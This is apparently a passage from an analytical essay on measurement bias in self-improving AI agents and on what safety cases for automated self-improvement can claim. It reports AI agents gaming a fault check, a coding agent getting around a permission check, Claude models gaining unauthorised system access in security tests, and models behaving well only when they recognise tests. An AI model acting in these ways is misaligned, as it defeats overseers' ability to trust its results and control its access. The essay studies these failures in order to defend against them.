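With μ = −1, s = 1 and e = 2, this gives the 4-point threshold from the earlier example. For the 1.5-billion model on TREC, early runs suggested μ = −9.4 and s = 7.1 for later rounds. The threshold is then about 12 points, or two items out of 16, at e = 8, and below 1 point at e = 2. The threshold can be large even when proposals do little harm, if they hardly differ from one another. For the 7-billion model on Banking77, μ was −0.2 and s was 0.6, so the threshold is 36 points at e = 8. When candidates do share an error, the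 right threshold also depends on how the whole batch scored.

Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average proposal neither helps nor harms. In the worst case, every proposal does the same small harm. Suppose each one makes the agent 1 point worse, the errors are as in the example with 16 items, and the agent draws new items every round. In about three rounds out of four, greedy acceptance then adopts a change that looks like an improvement, so after 20 rounds the agent has lost about 15 points.

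### A lucky version that blocks its successors

Reusing the items changes this result and may even protect the agent. If the current version was selected partly by luck, its score on the selection set is too high, and every later candidate has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

Suppose the present version has a true accuracy of 60%. The table shows the chance that a single new candidate scores higher than the present version on the same 16 items, if chance affects their scores independently.

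| Present version's score | Candidate is 5 points better | Candidate is 5 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 16 | 49% | 20% |
| 12 of 16 | 13% | 3% |

Two lucky items make the loop much stricter, so it rejects most real improvements along with nearly all harmful changes. If most proposals are harmful, the agent may still benefit overall.

The evidence for lock-in is indirect. With 16 items, the test overstated the gains from changes adopted in the first round by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. Later changes were compared with a version that the loop had already selected on the same items. The test overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, although the model for new items predicted 9.7. Lock-in would produce this pattern, but Hu and Tang didn't isolate the cause.

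It's also unclear how many good changes the loops missed. In runs with 256 items, 1.7% of candidates in the last ten rounds beat the current version on the selection set, while 16% beat it on the held-out set. But only 2.3% beat it on that set by more than 1.8 points, which is about the margin of error.

Drawing new items every round avoids lock-in, but it gave a worse final result in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. The loop adopted twice as many changes and gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The comparison was small, with three runs of each kind, but it agrees with the theory that greedy acceptance on new items lets in more harmful changes.

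### What the pre-registered runs found

The findings so far come from exploratory or after-the-fact analyses, but Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses of their main study in a dated plan before the first run. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 had finished. The table shows results for greedy acceptance, averaged over eight runs for each setting and test size. The excess is the final score on the selection set minus accuracy on the held-out set.

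| Model and task | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final selection scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. Using more items also led to better instructions on TREC but produced no detectable improvement on GSM8K.

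The results gave less support to the other hypotheses. In the exploratory runs, greedy acceptance on 16 items had lowered accuracy on Banking77 by 5.4 points, similar to the harm that ZayxShawn found with a very small model. In the pre-registered runs the loss was 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Over whole runs, no acceptance rule in the study reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 items, a Bayesian rule calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, and a rule that chose a candidate on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level rejected so many changes that it missed gains of 7.4 points on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

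Yet the Bayesian rule did help with single decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed individual choices on new items, greedy decisions with 16 items lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while decisions under the calibrated Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28. Lock-in may explain the difference, since reused items already make greedy acceptance strict, which leaves few mistakes for a stricter rule to prevent.

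These results don't refute strict tests on plentiful new evidence, such as those of the Statistical Gödel Machine. ZayxShawn's betting test rarely gets enough wins from 16 items to accept a change, and its guarantee doesn't hold when the agent reuses the items or picks the best of four candidates before the test. ZayxShawn also warns that a larger test set only postpones the problem in a long run, and that an agent seldom has a steady supply of new labelled items.

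### How far to trust a loop's own report

A better method for writing instructions didn't eliminate the overstatement. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, which has a language model study a program's failures and rewrite its instructions, then picks a version by its score on a validation set. With 16 validation items, the validation score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, while held-out accuracy rose by 19.2. On Banking77, the validation score rose by 18.8 points and held-out accuracy by 1.2. With 256 items, the two measures differed by at most 3 points.

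The larger validation set didn't make GEPA's instructions better, though. Within the same budget of evaluations, the small set allowed about ten times as many rewrites, which seems to have made up for the noisier choices. A small test set can therefore be reasonable for searching even if its scores are useless for reporting. When GEPA started from a program that was already good, the reported improvement was 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA's developers publish results on separate test sets, so this doesn't mean their claims are inflated. Hu and Tang planned the GEPA runs in a research log but changed the budget and added the measure of reported gain after some runs had finished, so these results are weaker evidence than the pre-registered ones.

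An audit gives a much better estimate of the gain than the loop's own report. After 19 rounds, Hu and Tang scored only the first and the current instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 items uses for selection. Across 151 such runs, the loop's own report was typically off by 15.5 points and the audit by 5.7. Shrinking each gain by a weight that the loop estimated from its own records removed most of the average bias. The typical error was still 10.7 points, because shrinkage can't correct an error that all the candidates share.

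An error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. Estimating gains of a few points reliably would take a few hundred items. The audit items also can't be used to choose changes. If an agent restarts whenever an audit result is disappointing, the audit items become another selection set.

Hu and Tang make no claim about recursive self-improvement. Their loops change only instructions, and the largest model proposing changes had 27 billion parameters. Hu and Tang didn't test agents or programming tasks.

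### Audits of other self-improvement methods

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study how to report a result after a search has finished. Their method, SIREN, takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of items that the search didn't use. It splits the pool in half ten times, each time using one half to give each candidate a weight and the other half to score the weighted mix. They tested it with 11 language models on mathematics and law questions. On mathematics with random search, reporting the highest score overstated the reference value by 3.1 points on average, while SIREN was almost exactly right.

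This comparison favors SIREN because the reference is the performance of SIREN's own mix. In that mix, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about a tenth more weight, so the mix performs close to the average of the shortlist. The best candidate may really be better than that. Even without reusing items, a method that picked a single winner on one half of them and scored it on the other half was also 2.3 points above the reference. The difference between this method and reporting the highest score is a better guide to the effect of reuse. It was 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and search method. SIREN's guarantee also assumes a fixed shortlist, so it doesn't cover a loop that then proposes new changes.

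Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, test whether changes to an agent's harness (its prompts, tools and control code) carry over to new tasks. They ran an automatic method for improving harnesses on 45 command-line tasks, used 10 others to pick the best harness, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate of three language models was 63.2% before and after the changes. With only 34 tasks, the study could have missed a gain of a few points.

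The search had access to test results, and the harness it chose solved 69.7% of all 89 tasks in a single attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original harness. The original solved 82.0% when it made five attempts at each task and kept one that passed. Much of the apparent improvement in a harness can therefore come from extra attempts.

The same study also contains good evidence for changing the harness. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, an agent that could revise its harness during the game scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 for one that could only refine its play. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 and the same number of actions. With a weaker model, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The agent was scored on the same game it adapted to, so specialising in that game was an advantage. The result doesn't show that the revised harness would help in a different game.

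A test can also show changes in a system that hasn't changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained copy of the language model Qwen3-8B the same evaluation as the trained versions. Between two runs on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem, the copy seemed to learn 6 problems and forget 9. Most of these differences came from how the server processed several requests together. In another test, the copy solved 7 of 25 hard problems that it had failed in all 128 earlier attempts, which a common measure would count as new ability.

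Requiring two correct answers instead of one did not fix that measure. The copy then showed no new ability in the first comparison, but over 110 comparisons it still seemed to gain the ability to solve 5.8% of the unsolved problems. Estimates of the noise are also noisy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that four repeated baseline tests are too few.

Under a stricter statistical test, training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, while three kinds of self-training improved results on 0 to 2. Self-training also removed some abilities. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, one method raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model could no longer solve 106 problems it had been able to solve before. Noise alone would account for about 8 of those losses. These results come from short training runs on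 one family of models, so longer self-training might still add new abilities.

Even the order of the tasks can change the result. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied web-browsing agents that write down lessons after each task and use them later. The benchmark's usual order happens to start with easy tasks. In that order, an agent with a memory called ReasoningBank solved 1.5 percentage points more tasks than one without memory, a difference that could be due to chance. In random order, it solved 4.5 points fewer.

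The optimizer's curse can't explain this loss, because the agent keeps its lessons without comparing their scores. The problem is closer to adopting untested changes. For instance, the agent often told itself to use a programming interface when it could only use a browser. Giving it clearer information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the loss. Memory also made results less repeatable in 17 of 24 comparisons, because an early accident affects every later task. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence for such a method, even on new tasks.

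### A held-out set that survives reuse

An agent can reuse a held-out set safely if it learns very little from each use. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this purpose. The agent can study its training data freely but can access the held-out set only through the algorithm. For each new version of the agent, the algorithm compares the average scores on the two sets. If they are close, the agent learns only that; otherwise, it receives the held-out average with random noise added.

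The noise keeps each answer from depending much on any single held-out item, so the agent can't gradually work out which versions score well on the held-out set by luck. The number of versions the algorithm can check grows exponentially with the number of held-out items, as long as the agent doesn't overfit its training data too often.

A second algorithm, SparseValidate, relies on counting. If the agent receives only yes-or-no answers, its next proposal depends on the held-out set only through those answers. After 100 answers, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, and so at most 2¹⁰⁰ versions that the agent could have reached. If the agent stops after five acceptances, the number falls to about 79 million. A correction for N candidates then covers every version that the agent might have ended with. With 10,000 held-out items, a standard bound allows the following error, with 95% confidence:

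| What the agent learned from the held-out set | Possible final versions | Largest overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.2 points |
| 100 answers, at most 5 acceptances | 79 million | 3.3 points |
| 100 answers, any pattern | 2¹⁰⁰ | 6.0 points |

Rare acceptances therefore also help by revealing less about the test. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Blum and Hardt used a similar argument to keep the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions accurate. But the bound is of little use for small test sets. With 64 items, the margin is already 15 points for a single version fixed in advance. The guarantee also assumes that the items represent the agent's future tasks, and that the agent learns about the items only from the algorithm's answers.

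### Changes that alter the judge

No amount of new test data helps if an agent changes its own scoring program to make it more lenient.

The chess agent that Everitt and colleagues describe shows why an agent should use its present utility function to judge a change to that function. Suppose the agent now earns an average reward of 0.5 per move. With γ = 0.9, its future is worth 5 points out of a possible 10. Once it switches to the function that always returns 1, it no longer has a reason to play well, and its chess reward falls to, say, 0.1 per move. The change raises the value of its future from 5 to 10 by the new function but lowers it to 1 by the present one. An agent that used the present function but didn't account for its successor playing differently would still predict 5, and so would see no reason to avoid the change.

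Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that avoids both mistakes and starts with an optimal policy will make essentially no changes to its goals or behaviour. The proof doesn't directly cover a self-improving agent, which starts with an imperfect policy, but that agent can apply the same principle by scoring both versions of itself with the old judge. Suppose the present version scores 60 under the old judge and the new version scores 72 under a new one, so the gain seems to be 12 points. If the new version scores only 57 under the old judge, it is 3 points worse by the old standard, and the change of judge added 15 points to its score.

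This only helps if the old judge measures the right thing. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model learned from its own majority vote, earning a reward for an answer if most of its other answers agreed. In one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between two updates while the model was breaking down. The share of its test answers that hit the length limit, mostly because of endless repetition, rose from 47% to 96%. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also reports an agent that gamed the check for a fault instead of fixing the fault.

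Relying on an old scoring program can also block its correction. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, faulty scoring programs sometimes marked correct work as wrong, and the agent wrote misleading lessons about its supposed failures. A repaired scoring program would look worse to anyone who trusted the faulty one. Choosing between them requires evidence that neither program produced, such as a person's check of the items on which they disagree.

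## What a safety case for automated self-improvement can claim

A developer who lets an agent change itself may have to convince others, such as auditors or a regulator, that the result is safe. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a self-improving agent also has to explain how the agent chose the change, because the same test result is weaker evidence when the agent found the change through a long search.

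### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument, evidence and assumptions. Suppose the developer of a household robot claims that a new version breaks something on fewer than one task in 1,000. The evidence is a test in which the robot did 3,000 tasks and broke nothing. The argument is that if the true rate were one in 1,000 or higher, a result this good would occur at most 5% of the time. The assumptions are that the test homes resemble real ones and that the robot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If either assumption is false, the test result is still correct but no longer supports the claim.

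In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted safety arguments for advanced AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Self-improvement seems to weaken all four. Each successful change makes the agent more capable, so an argument from inability holds only for a limited time. A change to the agent's tools may get around the controls, and evidence that one version is trustworthy may not hold for the next. The AI advisers may even be products of the same self-improvement loop as the system they judge.

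The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a published safety case. Its section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) is built around eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Another claim is that the company has considered enough routes to harm. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

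For an agent that edits itself, the central claim would be that a change it chose improves the system and leaves it no less safe. The safety claim has to allow a small margin of increase in the failure rate, because no finite test can show that two failure rates are exactly equal. If the old and new versions both fail on 1% of tasks, the developer needs about 4,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of half a percentage point with 95% confidence. If each version only has to be within half a point of the one before it, 20 changes could raise the failure rate by 10 points. Comparing every version with the same starting version prevents this.

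### Where selection enters

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of self-improvement into generating candidates, selecting one and committing to it. The test results in a safety case usually describe only the selected change, but interpreting them requires knowing how the candidates were generated and selected.

A measured gain of 4 points with a standard error of 2 is good evidence if the agent tried only one change. But if it tried 100 changes that do nothing, at least one would have a measured gain of 4 points or more about 90% of the time.

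An agent's learned model can bias the evidence for a safety case before any test takes place. If the model predicts harm as well as performance, an agent that searches for a large gain with no predicted harm may choose a change whose harm the model fails to predict. A developer who cites that prediction as evidence of safety is relying on the same error that led the agent to choose the change. Similarly, if the agent revises a change each time it fails a safety test and then takes the same test again, it may end up with a change whose harm the test doesn't detect.

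The developer also chooses which results go into the safety case. Suppose a change has no effect on safety and the developer runs 20 independent safety tests, each with a standard error of 2 points. The results would average about zero, but the best three would average about 2.9 points. A case that presented only those three would mislead even if every number in it were correct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded in an essay that in the company's reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The choice of measure matters too. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that evidence for self-improvement relies on tasks whose answers a program can check, and that progress on these doesn't show progress in the other skills that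 research requires.

### A screen that misses one unsafe change in twenty

Suppose a safety screen wrongly passes 5% of unsafe changes, and an agent tries 100 unsafe changes whose chances of passing are independent. The screen catches all of them with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so at least one passes with probability 99.4%, and five pass on average.

The agent's chance of adopting an unsafe change can be lower than 99.4%, because it probably tried safe changes as well and adopts only one. Say it tries 1,000 changes, of which 900 are safe, and the screen passes every safe one. About 905 changes remain, of which about five are unsafe. If the agent picked one at random, it would adopt an unsafe change about 0.6% of the time.

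But the agent picks the change with the highest performance score. The table shows what happens if scores follow a bell curve and unsafe changes score higher or lower on average than safe ones.

| Average advantage of unsafe changes, in standard deviations | Chance that the winning change is unsafe |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 85% |

If unsafe changes have even a modest average advantage, they are far more common at the far end of the distribution, where the winner comes from, than in the whole pool. A longer search goes further into that end. With an advantage of one standard deviation, searching 10,000 changes in the same proportions raises the chance that the winner is unsafe from 8% to 14%. With no advantage, the chance stays at 0.6% however long the search.

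Selecting changes for capability therefore favours undetected safety defects when those defects raise the agent's score. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a coding agent finds a way around a permission check, gets a high score for finishing the task and stores the workaround as a reusable skill. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks and misses the violation will keep favouring such changes. The effect disappears if the defect doesn't affect performance, such as a rare error in handling one type of file. It reverses if the defect makes the agent worse at its tasks, because the search then rejects the change even if no safety check catches it.

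The 99.4% figure also assumes that the screen's errors on different changes are independent. If the 100 unsafe changes are small variations on one flawed idea, the screen may pass or fail nearly all of them together. The chance that at least one gets through is then close to 5%, but if one does, nearly all the others will too.

Checking the winning change with a second, different screen can greatly reduce the chance of adopting an unsafe one. If unsafe changes have an advantage of two standard deviations, and the second screen also misses 5% of them but for unrelated reasons, that chance falls from 44% to about 2%. It stays at 44% if the second screen misses the same changes as the first. Gong and colleagues suggest including security checks in the selection, which stops the agent from rewarding violations that the checks detect. But the search may then find unsafe changes that pass the checks,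 so their miss rate could rise well above 5%. Developers would need to keep at least one screen out of the selection.

### What the case should disclose

No existing standard for self-improving agents seems to specify how a safety case should deal with selection. The six disclosures below are inferences from the statistics in the earlier sections, and each has a drawback.

The developer should state how many candidates the agent considered, including those it rejected on a forecast alone. Keeping a log is easy, but deciding what to count is harder. Near-copies share most of their errors, so a raw count exaggerates the effect of the search. Auditors who distrusted any large count would also discourage useful exploration and tempt developers to leave out failures. *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, recommends tamper-proof experiment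 logs, which would make omissions harder.

A safety case should list each predicted gain beside the gain that tests later found. The comparison shows how far the forecasts overstate gains and whether the gap is growing, as it did in Lin and colleagues' run with fixed records. It takes almost no extra work for changes that the agent tests anyway. The list has to include tested changes that the agent rejected. The changes it kept did well in tests partly by luck, so listing only those would make the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

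A safety case should take the size of the improvement from a fresh audit and report the margin of error. Hu and Tang's 64-item audits were too imprecise to measure gains of a few points, and rare harms take far more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a changed agent deletes a user's files on fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks without a deletion. That is too much testing for a small rewrite of an instruction. Developers could audit small changes in batches instead, but a harmful one might then stay in use until the next audit, and a failed audit wouldn't show which change caused the failure.

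An error budget should cover the whole sequence of changes, because 100 unsafe changes are as likely to produce a false pass over a year as in a day. To keep the chance of any false pass among those 100 below 5%, the screen can miss only about one unsafe change in 2,000. Showing that it is this accurate requires testing it on about 6,000 known unsafe examples without a miss. A strict budget can also block good changes, as it did in Wu and colleagues' simulations. It seems better to apply the strict budget to the safety claim and to changes that are hard to undo, and to tolerate more mistakes about small performance gains.

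Readers also need to know who wrote the tests, who chose the items and who can alter either. The Chinese commentary proposes dividing the steps of self-improvement among different systems, so that no system approves a change it proposed, and requiring people to approve every major change. Outside control delays good changes while evaluators work, and the evaluators need access to confidential material and may know the system less well than its developers do.

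The developer should also explain in the case how it would reverse a change, including which earlier version still exists, who can restore it, and which effects of the change would remain. Storing old versions costs little. Anthropic already argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats, and developers could use the same division to set the standard of evidence here. If reversal is quick and complete, a developer can adopt a change on weaker evidence and miss fewer improvements. Restoring the old version would do little to remedy a change that leaks data or copies the agent to another computer.

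### Current reviews and proposals

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety cases. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this claim.

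In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

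Limited capability is a weak foundation for a safety case for automated self-improvement, which aims to remove those limits. The margin may already be narrow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

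The reviews also depend heavily on the access Anthropic gives. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, with no company veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

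Giving reviewers more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. This arrangement protects the reviewers' judgement from selective evidence, but outsiders have to trust that judgement.

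In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement and measures to pace frontier AI. He opposes a general pause. For the speed limit, he suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a model with significantly greater capabilities may help develop the next model. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version.

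A waiting period would leave time for a fresh audit before a flawed model could influence its successor. It wouldn't determine what the audit measures or correct for the number of candidates. A loop that improves in small steps might also never trigger the waiting period. Ten changes that each improve performance by 2% compound to about 22%, although no single step looks significant. Regulators could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one that completed a waiting period.

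The delay to AI progress would probably be modest. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a full 60-to-90-day wait would postpone complete automation of AI research by about two months, even if the rule covered every incremental improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Research would continue with the previous model during the wait, which limits both the benefits missed and the extra time for safety work.

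It is less clear when such rules should apply. When staff at the Institute for Security and Technology announced a programme on self-improvement, they noted that there are no agreed signals for when an AI's self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to develop practical risk thresholds and procedures for responding when a system reaches them. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the programme's leader, Jackson, asks how to distinguish ordinary AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which set-ups need stronger safeguards. For the reasons above, a useful threshold might depend on the number of candidate changes and the agent's control over its tests, as well as on its capabilities.

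*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example of a fixed acceptance gate in a research system. Its loop attacks a language model to find weaknesses, tries several ways of training it to resist, and tests the resulting versions at the gate. To pass, a version must be safer, still follow instructions and not refuse too many harmless requests. The loop promotes the passing version with the largest measured safety gain, and stops if none passes. The search procedure and evaluation protocol never change, and the limits on lost abilities are set relative to the initial model, so permitted losses can't build up from round to round.

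Choosing the largest measured gain still favours versions with lucky scores, so ReSI probably overstates the gain on the items it uses for selection. X-Teaming, which attacks a model over several turns of conversation, provides stronger evidence because the loop didn't use it in training. Its average success rate against four models fell from 86% to 31%, a drop far too large for luck in selection to explain. This is much better evidence that the models became safer than that they are safe, since almost a third of the attacks still succeeded.

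No published safety case seems to correct for how many candidates a change was chosen from. In Anthropic's section on misalignment, none of the eight main claims or four main limitations concerns how many models or training runs the company compared. This omission matters less for a company that releases a few large models a year than it would for an agent that tries thousands of edits. Wu and colleagues' error budget does correct for the number of candidates, but it is a rule for accepting changes, not a safety case.

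*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against using safety cases to control the pace of AI development, because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Approval would then depend on unprincipled judgements made under strong pressure to continue. A rule that only blocks dangerous deployments would also not prevent the theft of a company's methods, and it might act too late. Westover would rather restrict the use of new models in AI research immediately, for example with a six-month lag. He accepts that safety cases could instead delay benefits for too long.

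The pressure to approve could create another form of selection. Suppose auditors wrongly accept 10% of safety cases for unsafe systems, and a developer whose case is rejected can submit a rewritten one. If the auditors' errors are independent, an unsafe system has a 41% chance of being approved within five attempts. Auditors could reduce this chance by keeping a record of failed submissions and requiring new evidence with each new case.

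Even specialists may disagree about what a safety case has to show. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a working group at an AI safety event that tried to list conditions for proceeding with recursive self-improvement. Suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems. He thinks the members had different outcomes in mind. He also warns that people might keep approving steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that they are safe. If an agent writes its own safety case, it may get better at persuading auditors without becoming safer.

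### Whether deception and weak monitoring matter more

A safety case may face more serious problems than the optimizer's curse. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them can pass a fresh audit as easily as an old one. Counting candidates or setting an error budget won't expose such a model. Weak monitoring can also leave a harmful change in place for months, even if the change is easy to reverse.

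Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the monitoring problem. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The assumption that the tests were isolated was false, and correcting for selection would not have revealed the error.

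Deception and weak monitoring probably matter more for catastrophic harm than overstated performance gains do. An overstated gain usually wastes effort, while a deceptive model might do lasting damage. Jurkovic and colleagues concentrated on such risks, and examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

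Selection can make a rare deceptive change much more likely to be adopted. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 recognises tests and always gets the highest score on them. An agent that picks candidates at random adopts a deceptive one once in 10,000 rounds on average. If the agent compares 1,000 candidates and takes the one with the highest score, it adopts a deceptive one in nearly 10% of rounds. A quantilizer that draws at random from the best-scoring 10% would adopt a deceptive one at most once in 1,000 rounds on average, even if no test could detect the deception.
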